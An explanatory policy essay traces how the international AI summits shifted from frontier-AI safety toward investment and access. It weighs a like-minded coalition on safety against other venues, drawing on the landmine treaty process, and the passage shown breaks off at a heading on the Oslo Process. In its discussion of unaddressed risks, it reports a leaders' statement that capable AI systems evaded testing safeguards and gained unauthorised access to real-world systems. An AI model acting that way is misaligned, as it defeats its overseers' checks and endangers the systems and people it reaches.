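# Forming coalitions of like-minded countries for AI safety outside the large summits

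## How the AI summits moved from safety to investment and access

Since 2023, governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. The first dealt mainly with the dangers of the most capable AI systems. By the fourth, investment, AI adoption and wider access to AI took up most of the agenda. One proposal is for states that still see unaddressed risks to continue the safety work in a like-minded coalition, a group that cooperates because its members share a view of a problem, whether or not they are allies. Such a group would sign a minilateral agreement, which is made among a few states chosen for a purpose rather than open to all from the start. Whether the plan makes sense depends partly on what the summits achieved and why they changed.

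The summits originally focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments worry that people will misuse these models, for example to break into computer networks or develop a biological weapon. They also worry about loss of control, where a system acts in ways that its developers did not intend and cannot reliably stop. Outsiders find both risks hard to judge because the developers hold the models and run many of the tests themselves. Several governments have therefore set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The UK launched the first one around the time of the Bletchley summit, as its government told Parliament.

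All four summits ended in political declarations, which states sign without taking on legal obligations. A treaty binds the states that join it under international law, and many countries need a vote in parliament before they can ratify one. Governments can agree on a declaration quickly, and a later government can ignore it without breaking the law. For example, the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes the Paris text as a "non-binding instrument" and records that officials received the final version on 4 February 2025. Every national delegation had voted for it by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

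| Summit | Host and official title | Signatories of the main text | Safety content of that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | UK, AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU | Recognition of misuse and control risks; a joint agenda on frontier AI |
| May 2024 | South Korea, AI Seoul Summit | 11, including the EU | A second text, by ministers, had a pledge to define thresholds for severe risk |
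| February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair, AI Action Summit | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Praise for the earlier summits; no new safety commitments |
| February 2026 | India, AI Impact Summit | 87 countries and two organisations, later 91 in all | Security and trustworthiness in general terms; voluntary tools |

### Bletchley and Seoul

The signatories of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), including the United States and China, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and diplomatically described loss of control as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (alignment is the match between what a system does and what people want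 from it). Their agenda was for governments to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and for each to develop its own policies in response, including ways to test models. They added that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

That was a lot for 28 countries to agree on, but the declaration contains almost no commitments that a government could break. The signatories "resolve", "encourage" and "affirm", and the only date they set is for another meeting in 2024. They also wrote about climate, human rights, the digital divide and help for developing countries, so the themes that later crowded out safety were already present as secondary topics.

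On the second day, a smaller group went further. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the EU joined ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, in a statement on working together to test models. China did not take part. So even at the summit most focused on safety, only some of those present took on the more practical work.

The governments at Bletchley planned a small virtual summit, co-hosted by South Korea, within six months and a full summit in France after that, Chambers reported in *Technology Record*. The AI Seoul Summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024 and arguably produced the most specific promises of the series. Companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to write safety frameworks that set out how they will look for dangerous abilities in their models and what they will do if they find them. Governments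 made a matching promise, quoted in Transformer's *Leaked*, to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and they hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers an agreed action when a model reaches it, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen.

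The Washington think tank CSIS counts 11 signatories for Seoul, mostly Western, in *France's AI Action Summit*. Those 11 signed the leaders' declaration, while ministers from a larger group of countries made the pledge on thresholds in a separate statement. The leaders' declaration was for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI", and the words "innovative" and "inclusive" were an early sign of the summits' shift toward investment and access.

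### Paris

France held the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its five topics were AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The summit produced the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which has six priorities, including growth, jobs, environmental sustainability and wider access to AI. Its concrete measures are a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on AI's effects on work.

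The statement says little about safety. Its signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other things, and they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". The statement doesn't mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. It also omits the thresholds, although governments in Seoul had set this summit as the deadline for proposals. The only risk the signatories promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity" from false or manipulated content.

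The companies did better on their part of the Seoul agreement. According to CSIS, many of those that signed the commitments complied, but none presented its framework at the event.

Reports of how many countries signed range from 57 to 61, and much of the spread comes from how people counted. The Élysée, the French president's office, first released a list with 58 numbered country entries and 15 organisations, but Estonia appears twice, which leaves 57 countries. The list published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) includes Estonia once and adds Cambodia, making 58 countries. The EU and the African Union Commission bring the total to 60, and readers can check this count name by name. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs together, while AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) cites the Élysée for 61 countries, excluding regional bodies.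 Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* adds the two regional bodies to those 61 countries, making 63. Late signatures could explain the higher numbers.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's statement. A British spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. The prime minister's spokesperson told Reuters that Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest. The US government gave no immediate reason. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This fits Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. According to TVC News, he said he had come "to talk about AI opportunity"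 rather than AI safety. He also warned Europe against heavy regulation.

By their stated reasons, the British government objected to what the text left out and the American government to what it included. There is some reason to doubt the British explanation. Days before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's safety institute, told Transformer that if the United States declined to sign, the UK should strongly consider declining as well. Britain could have acted both for its stated reason and from a wish to stay close to Washington, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each mattered.

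In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye were all at Bletchley but are not among the 58 signatories, which include China. The lists don't show whether these four countries refused or simply did not get round to signing.

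### New Delhi and the road to Geneva

India named its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. This time both the United States and the United Kingdom signed the declaration, as did China and Russia. The number of signatories again depends on when they were counted. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports 86 countries and two organisations at the announcement. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, which credits the Indian government's press bureau, gives a total of 91.

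The declaration has seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, science, energy efficiency and what the signatories call democratising AI resources. The pillar closest to safety is "Secure and Trusted AI", in which they recognise the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures and technical solutions, and welcome the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration, which does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

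The New Delhi Declaration's focus on affordable computing power and shared tools may be more useful to a government in Nairobi or Dhaka than a paragraph on thresholds. But the declaration does not mention that the same governments had agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. Fortune judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments" in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

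Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* sets out two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety is back in the description, but only as one of three adjectives in the second priority. The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to run the project, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the next summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

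### How a summit's agenda changes

The change of government in Washington in January 2025 certainly contributed to the shift, but the dates suggest it was not the only cause. The threshold pledge made in Seoul in May 2024 already calls the next meeting "the AI Action Summit in France", so France had dropped the word "safety" from the title by then, half a year before the US election. The summit series has no charter or permanent secretariat to hold a host to the previous agenda, so each host can rename and reorganise the event.

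A summit's title shapes its programme. The Paris summit was about "action" on five topics, and safety was only part of one of them, the track on trust. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes work in that track on the network of safety institutes, the international scientific report on AI safety and the Seoul company commitments. But Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, recounts that organisations hastily arranged their own sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, while the discussion of the scientific report ended up in a back room. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, set the tone; Transformer reports that she had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". Hosts know that names send signals. Swiss officials told ThePrint that they chose the plain "Geneva AI Summit" to suggest inclusivity and neutrality.

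The host also decides whom to invite. Britain capped its summit at about 100 people from 30 countries, mostly ones with more advanced AI industries. France, by CSIS's figures, brought in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. Most of the additional countries have no frontier developer to supervise, and their pressing problem is that they lack technology that others have. António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, made their case in Paris when he warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, the two officials who chaired the summit's governance working group, describes seven months of preparatory meetings among 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups.

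Some people think the new priorities are the right ones. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcome the move away from Bletchley's "'AI safety' rhetoric" and its focus on existential threats, though they were disappointed with Paris as a whole. Their view suggests that safety was not simply pushed aside by people who had not thought about it. However, including more countries makes it harder to negotiate details. A hundred governments can endorse inclusive AI, but far fewer have the staff to negotiate over the level of biological capability at which a developer should stop.

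The need for consensus is another factor, because every signatory must accept the wording of a joint declaration. Hosts also want the biggest names on the list, so a large participant can ask for deletions and expect a hearing. The Paris summit, the usual example, is weaker evidence of this than it looks. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Times* reported that the United States had stipulated that the statement must not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final statement mentions both the UN and the environment. It leaves out existential risk, but so did the draft of 30 January that Transformer published. Either the Americans got that deletion very early or, more likely given Bouverot's views, the French had never put it in. The United States failed to get two of the three omissions it had reportedly asked for, and it did not sign the statement.

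The drafts do show that the need for consensus changed the text on a smaller matter. The version in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, has a sentence recording that participants had worked towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". Four days later, that sentence had been replaced by one in which participants merely took note of discussions in international forums. The account of the mapping appeared instead in Singh and Verdier's own statement. Somebody presumably objected to including it, since text that not everyone will sign usually goes into a chair's statement.

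New Delhi better illustrates how a large participant can influence a declaration. The Americans had disliked the language on multilateralism, diversity and the environment in Paris. India's declaration does not mention the United Nations, diversity or climate. It does include "respecting national sovereignty", energy efficiency and those ten uses of "voluntary", and the United States signed it. Nearly all of this was already in the 10 February 2026 draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). This suggests that India wrote the text with the likely objections in mind, and that a participant whose objections are known in advance may never need to ask for changes.

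Investment is the last pressure, and probably the least discussed. A summit takes a good deal of a host's money and attention, and announcements of new capital give the host something to show for it at home. Emmanuel Macron presented €109 billion in mostly private investment for French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion European programme. In the official text of his speech on the first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), Macron greets entrepreneurs and investors straight after ministers and heads of state. CSIS observes that the large guest list made agreement harder but served France's aim of drawing interest to its AI sector.

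A host's interest in investment affects safety fairly directly, because the companies it hopes will invest are often the ones whose models the safety sessions are about. Neither side gains from publicly discussing risks on the day an investment is announced. In Paris, the companies that had written safety frameworks used the main stage to talk about innovation and launch products. A year later, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed that the New Delhi summit had brought more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges. Switzerland has a similar but quieter interest. It wants to use the summit to position itself as "a dynamic research and innovation hub", with human rights as one focus of the programme, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025).

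## Deciding whether safety work needs a forum of its own

A government that wants the risks of frontier AI back on the international agenda can lobby the next summit host, hold its own meetings beside the summit, or take the work to an existing organisation instead of starting a new group. The argument for a separate coalition depends on four claims: that some severe risks remain unaddressed, that the summits no longer deal with them, that combining safety with other aims weakens both, and that a dedicated group would do better. People can agree that the summits no longer focus on safety and still doubt that a small group could do much about it.

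### The case for a separate forum

In a 2025 commentary for RUSI, written soon after the Paris summit, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh expected people to try to steer the next summit, in India, back towards the aims of Bletchley. He thought this "would be a mistake". He argued that a summit covering extreme risks, faster AI development, diversity and social harms all at once would confuse issues that are easier to understand separately. It would also create tension between the groups that care about each issue, and the final text would probably be too weak to help with any of them.

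Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted safety and security to have their own channels, with technical and security experts closely involved. He also expected this to suit Washington better, because work on a few of the most advanced models does not require the kind of broad regulation that JD Vance had attacked in Paris. He suggested starting with the British and American safety institutes, then adding allies that are strong in AI. Countries on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, could help the two sides reach a common view of the risks. Cooperation might begin with keeping powerful models out of the hands of criminals and other non-state groups, because China, the United States and Britain all have far more computer systems to defend than any such group does.

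Ó hÉigeartaigh's essay supports a narrow agenda, but it gives much less support to a coalition of only middle powers (states with real economic or diplomatic weight that are not superpowers). He wrote that international cooperation "realistically needs US buy-in".

In June 2026, BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported that some of the experts who want such a coalition think Canada could lead it. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes an international body that would set common safety standards. Developers would have to show national authorities that their systems are safe, and countries could eventually deny market access to developers that did not comply. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, have made a more general case for cooperation in small groups. According to the Brussels think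 tank CEPS (2026), Carney prefers "variable geometry" to a single institution. Under this approach, like-minded states form different groups for different problems.

### Whether the risks are unaddressed

Loss of control was largely a prediction at Bletchley, but by September 2026 governments could point to actual events. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by a group of leaders, says that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Experts still disagree about how serious the danger is. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norwegian AI researchers differ on the specific risks and the pace of development. But governments have not finished even the work they set themselves in Seoul, where they promised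 to define capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the September call does not specify any.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, accepts that there is a danger but thinks politicians have misunderstood it. In the Swiss news site cash.ch's report on the September call, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that society is losing control of the companies rather than the technology. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on in the meantime, but the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European legislation and existing laws against computer intrusion. He believes the threat of prison for executives, or fines in the billions, would quickly end the reckless behaviour.

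This is a good reason for EU governments to enforce their own laws before they spend much time on a new declaration. Existing laws help other governments less, since Canada or Kenya cannot bring a case under EU or American law. A prosecution for computer intrusion also starts only after the intrusion. Governments that want testing before release, or early warning of incidents abroad, still need some form of cooperation.

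### Whether the summits can recover

Giulia Torchio of the European Policy Centre, another Brussels think tank, disagreed with Ó hÉigeartaigh about the remedy. In *The Paris Summit*, published three days after the summit closed, Torchio (2025) acknowledged that the final statement contained no substantial commitments on safety, but argued that determined engagement in the series "remains the best hope" for international coordination. She wrote that Brazil, India and China had all acknowledged the risks of AI, and that the summits could still help like-minded countries cooperate. She also thought Europe should treat the new interest in growth as an opportunity while still enforcing its own rules.

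Torchio's advice looks weaker after the New Delhi declaration, which has very little on safety. The summits now do less on the subject she wanted countries to discuss, but they have become more useful in one respect, because they gather more of the countries that matter. The United States and Britain returned as signatories, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) finds that the series has grown in scale and in global participation.

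An earlier plan was meant to prevent this. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo published a month before the Paris summit, proposed rebuilding the series around advanced AI, with two tracks. In Track 1, a core group of countries and the leading companies would deal with the governance of the most capable systems. Track 2 would deal with AI in the public interest and be open to many more countries. The memo's 30 authors include Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit, and researchers from China and Google DeepMind, though not every author agrees with every recommendation.

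| Design question | Options | Main trade-off | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Advanced AI only; advanced AI and its benefits; advanced AI and wider topics | A narrow scope helps progress on risk but can look too negative | Two tracks |
| Host | Fixed rotation; bids; rotation between regions; joint hosts | Bidding finds committed hosts but favours rich countries | Bids within a regional rotation, two years ahead |
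| Secretariat | The host's own staff; a small lasting team; an independent office | Continuity costs money and can limit the host | A small lasting team |
| Participants | Host's choice; fixed criteria; core group plus guests; all countries | Small groups decide more easily but seem exclusive | Core group in Track 1, wider group in Track 2 |
| Agenda | Host alone; parallel workstreams; three successive hosts together; steering committee | Free hosts can respond to new concerns but may drop earlier work | A committee for Track 1, the host for Track 2 |
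| Frequency | Yearly with working groups; every six months; yearly with an interim meeting | Frequent meetings keep up with AI but burden small governments | Yearly with an interim meeting |

The recommendation about the agenda matters most for safety, because a committee of Track 1 members could have kept safety on the agenda whatever the host preferred. It is also the hardest to adopt, since hosts would have to give up some of the control that makes hosting attractive. Velasco and colleagues acknowledged that too much structure could undermine the political will that the summits depend on. Governments have since followed some of the easier advice, such as naming hosts well in advance, but not the advice on a secretariat.

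*The AI Summit Series*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, proposes something similar, with an agenda closely aligned to the work of the safety institutes. Both plans need the agreement of the hosts and participants who have been moving the summits away from safety. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* had already warned in 2024 that the process would succeed only if it stayed focused on safety.

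### Whether safety suffers from company

The New Delhi summit and, less directly, the growth of unofficial meetings have since supported Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that mixed agendas produce weak texts. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* reports that the official programme of recent summits narrowed and that people who work on safety and ethics moved to side events, which have gradually become more formal. Even the word "safety" covers quite different problems. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking down AI safety* warns that talks can become too general unless they deal with distinct risks separately, and that people with different priorities may misunderstand each other and stop contributing. A new forum would have the same trouble if it tried to discuss bioweapons, loss of control and disinformation in one session.

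There is a serious historical argument for discussing safety alongside benefits rather than in a separate forum. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, cites early nuclear diplomacy, especially the 1955 Geneva conference. The organisers focused on sharing technical knowledge about the safe civilian use of nuclear energy, which drew attention to nuclear safety and led to an international forum on nuclear governance during the Cold War. Talking about benefits gave technical officials from rival governments a reason to meet, and they could then discuss civilian and military risks as well.

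The comparison works only in part. Nuclear engineers could explain both how to run a reactor and how it might fail, so the same people could discuss benefits and dangers. The Paris organisers put safety beside the future of work and cultural policy, which need different experts. Middle powers also have less to offer than the nuclear powers had in 1955, because companies in the United States and China own most of the leading models. Campos and Touzet would first try two tracks like those in the Oxford memo, and would create a new forum only if that failed. They do not propose a return to mixed summits.

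The September call shows how a coalition can apply the nuclear lesson on a small scale. Its signatories, who include Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, want stronger oversight without widening the gap in access to the benefits of AI, and they ask for countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation. Nobody has shown that these phrases persuaded the three countries to sign, but they were easy to add and concern the same models and tests as the rest of the text. A safety forum can probably make such additions safely, but adding whole topics, such as employment or culture, that have their own experts and disputes is much riskier.

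### Whether a smaller group would do better

Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted that a narrower focus would make American support easier to obtain, but in the few cases since, the breadth of the agenda seems to have mattered less to Washington than the content of the text. The United States rejected the broad Paris statement but signed the equally broad New Delhi declaration, which had little of the language it disliked. When Macron called leaders and companies together to discuss safety in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign the resulting Paris Call (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). A safety forum may therefore draw an American official without getting the United States to sign its agreement.

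The other doubt is about power. An AI policy adviser told BetaKit that if Carney announced that Canada wanted to pause AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada does not have the right chips. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition with more influence. The article contrasts Canada with the United States, which had halted the release of an Anthropic model the week before. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were calling for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that it could lead one. Some experts want Carney to lead a middle-power group, but he has not committed to working without the United States.

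A small group can at least move quickly and keep to its subject. Its ability to change what companies do depends on who its members are and what they can offer or withhold. A government therefore needs to decide what work the group would do before deciding whether to create a new forum.

### Which work still needs a home

The early summits produced shared science, won commitments from companies, started joint testing, brought American and Chinese officials together, and got the attention of national leaders. Other bodies have taken over some of this work.

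Existing bodies already cover shared science fairly well. The Bletchley process led to an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the UN now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), the panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, the day of the Finnish-Norwegian call. António Guterres encouraged experts from the AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel. A coalition that founded another panel would gain little and would have to compete for the same scientists.

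Company commitments have no regular forum. The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to write safety frameworks and not to deploy models above the level of risk that they themselves considered intolerable. Campos and Touzet report that the Paris programme included no follow-up on those promises. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call in November 2026, but Google and Meta did not. A small group of states can evidently get companies to take part, though not all of the important ones.

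Technical staff already have a forum for joint testing in the international network of AI safety institutes. In early 2025, its members came from nine countries, including the United States and Britain, plus the EU's AI Office. But the institutes are not regulators. As Brookings noted in 2024, the network also needs agreement on risk thresholds and on a process for testing. Officials can run an evaluation together without agreeing on what their governments will do if a model fails it. That political decision is the item on the list that most clearly lacks a forum, and a coalition could take it on.

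A coalition that excludes the United States and China cannot bring them together, but the AI summits and the UN still can. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, as the first international AI forum where all 193 member states sat at the same table. As the article's title suggests, the two countries can attend the same forum without agreeing.

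Leaders' attention is the hardest to secure because they can focus on only a few subjects at a time. In the year from July 2026, an EU country's AI official might have to prepare for the UN dialogue, the September call, Macron's meeting, a summit of EU leaders, a second UN dialogue in May 2027 and the Geneva summit in June. Each new forum adds more briefings and drafts for the same few people.

### Four options and their costs

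Once a government has identified the safety work that existing forums don't cover, it can compare four ways of doing it. The entries below are rough judgements based on the summits and the initiatives of 2026.

| Option | Officials' time | Leaders' attention | Access to Washington | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the summit | Moderate, but repeated with each new host | High, shared with investment and adoption | Good, if the text is mild | The host and some large participants want safety back |
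| Run a parallel track | Low, since delegations are already there | Low, unless leaders agree to drop in | Good for informal talks | The work needs experts more than a joint text |
| Use an existing body | Low at first, then set by the body's procedures | Depends on who holds the chair | Depends on membership | The body has the right members and its chair is willing |
| Found a new forum | High: invitations, negotiation, staff and follow-up | High at the launch, uncertain afterwards | Weakest, with attendance likelier than a signature | No other venue will take the work |

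Strengthening safety work within the large summits is worth trying first when the next host is sympathetic, and the Swiss have included safe use of AI in their priorities for 2027. A government could test the organisers' commitment by asking for a formal session on thresholds, with time in the ministers' programme and a place in the final text. If they offer only a panel discussion, the government will still have time to make other plans.

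A small parallel track already exists. AI Safety Connect, a series of meetings on the safety and security of advanced AI, held its second gathering during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with policymakers, scientists and leaders of non-governmental organisations, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. At its session at the New Delhi summit, panellists agreed that the next 12 to 24 months would be critical for setting up effective governance, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Such meetings cost little, and officials can speak more freely than in a negotiation, but attendees usually can't commit their governments to anything. A parallel track can therefore prepare a decision on thresholds, but ministers would have to make it elsewhere.

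Using an existing body avoids the need to create rules and hire staff, but the body can drift in the same way as the summits. Brookings notes that in a recent year, almost half the speakers at the UN telecommunications agency's annual AI summit in Geneva came from technology companies. A body's priorities can also change with its chair. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), but a G20 presidency lasts a year and the next chair may have other plans.

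A new forum is the most demanding option and should normally be the last resort. Its founders have to find a lasting budget and keep explaining why some countries are not invited. A new forum is justified when the work needs a firm commitment from several states, those states are willing to make it, and every existing venue includes someone who would block it. If the willing states cannot yet say what they would commit to, a parallel track is a better place to work that out.

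The choice also affects who takes the lead. Velasco and colleagues drew up a possible Track 1 of 15 countries and the EU, based on criteria such as AI capability and expertise. Eight of the 16 signed the September call, counting the European Commission for the EU. Finland and Norway, which started the call, are not on the list. A reformed summit with strict criteria could have excluded both from the main talks.

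### What the timing of the 2026 initiatives suggests

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2025 that a major security incident could make governments take AI risks more seriously, which is roughly what happened. The September call cites recent incidents, and Anews reports that Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said he and Stubb had acted on concerns from people in the AI companies. The next AI summit was nine months away, so leaders who wanted to respond within weeks had to do it elsewhere. This is a practical argument for a smaller group that can meet at short notice.

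The incidents were probably only part of the explanation. Carney and Stubb had been promoting cooperation among like-minded countries since at least March, so they had a method ready when a suitable problem appeared. Without that groundwork, collecting the signatures of leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission would have been harder.

Macron's role is more surprising, because he had hosted the summit that turned the series towards investment, and France did not sign the September call. Seven weeks later he gathered around 50 participants, most of them by video, and spoke of "real risks to our collective security". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits earlier work including the Seoul commitments and the September call, but not Macron's own summit or the one in New Delhi.

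Even the man who did most to broaden the series may now see a need for separate safety talks. But his change of direction also supports Torchio's case, because if a host can move towards safety within two years, a future summit can too, especially after another incident. The change was also only partial. The Paris Call opens with the economic and social benefits of AI, and its signatories say they aim to lay the foundations for "safe adoption".

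The two initiatives have not produced a settled coalition either. Five of the six countries that signed the Paris Call had already signed the September call, and France was the only addition. Britain and Japan joined the November meeting but did not sign, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*. Campos and Touzet had hoped in 2025 for a British-European bloc on AI risk, but Britain signed neither text. The organisers released the September call in the week of the UN General Assembly and the Paris Call on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Using existing events gave them something close to a parallel track and let them act quickly without building an institution.

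Attention soon shifted to AI adoption. Four days after the Paris Call, EU leaders met in Dublin for their first summit on AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers, warned them, but their main message was that Europe must adopt AI faster, as Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reports. Macron called for more investment and quicker decisions. Three days later, La Lettre's *Sommet Adopt AI* (2026) described plans for an AI adoption summit under his patronage, with a private dinner where start-up founders could pitch to 40 senior military and civilian figures. Governments that want to use the attention after an incident should probably have a text and a list of partners ready in advance.

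## Treaties made by leaving a blocked forum: landmines and cluster munitions

Governments have twice started a new forum because countries in an existing one could not agree, and both times they had a binding treaty ready to sign in little more than two years. Canada started the first in 1996 to ban anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Norway started the second in 2006 to ban cluster munitions, bombs or shells that scatter many small explosives over a wide area.

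Both countries were leaving the same forum, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its members negotiate by consensus, so a few opponents can block a proposal that most members want.

### The Ottawa Process

The CCW's members finished a review of their landmine rules on 3 May 1996. They tightened the rules but did not ban landmines, although more than 40 states already supported a ban. As the review closed, Canada announced that it would host a meeting for states that wanted one. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Maslen and Herby both worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and attended the final negotiations.

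Fifty states took part fully in that meeting, held in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, and another 24 sent observers. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended it by asking all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet written. The other governments had not expected this, and only about 50 of them publicly supported a complete ban at the time. But the UN secretary-general, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (a coalition of non-governmental groups) and the head of the ICRC immediately backed him.

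Austria circulated a first draft of the treaty within weeks. A core group of ten states promoted the treaty and supported regional meetings, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Ottawa Process*. In February 1997, 111 states discussed the text in Vienna, and Austria revised it a month later. In April, 121 states met in Bonn to discuss only how to check compliance. In June, 156 states met in Brussels, where 97 signed a declaration that the treaty must ban the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines.

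Only states that had formally supported that declaration could participate and vote in the final negotiations, which opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997. Everyone else could attend as an observer. If the participants could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority was enough. A government therefore had to accept the treaty's purpose before it could help shape the text, and no government could block it alone.

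The United States tested these rules when it announced in August that it would take part fully, then asked for exceptions, including for Korea and for anti-personnel mines in mixed weapons systems. The other delegations refused. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, judged that African states, which made up about a third of the participants, were numerous enough to keep any concession to the Americans from winning a two-thirds majority. The United States pulled out after about a month, with no substantive change to the final draft.

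The negotiators were much more flexible about timetables. Austria originally wanted states to destroy their stockpiles within one year and clear their minefields within five. The final treaty allows four years for stockpiles and ten for clearance, and badly affected countries can ask for more time. The treaty has no exceptions for wartime, and states cannot opt out of individual provisions when they join.

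Campaigners had no vote, but they influenced the treaty's wording. The CCW defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. The ICRC feared that governments would claim their mines had some other primary purpose, so it and the campaign persuaded negotiators to drop "primarily". The campaign also secured a provision on helping survivors return to work and social life.

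ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly report of the landmine campaign and its sister coalition on cluster munitions, counts 122 countries that signed the treaty on 3 December 1997, while Maslen and Herby count 121. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, after 40 states had ratified it. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have never joined.

### The Oslo Process

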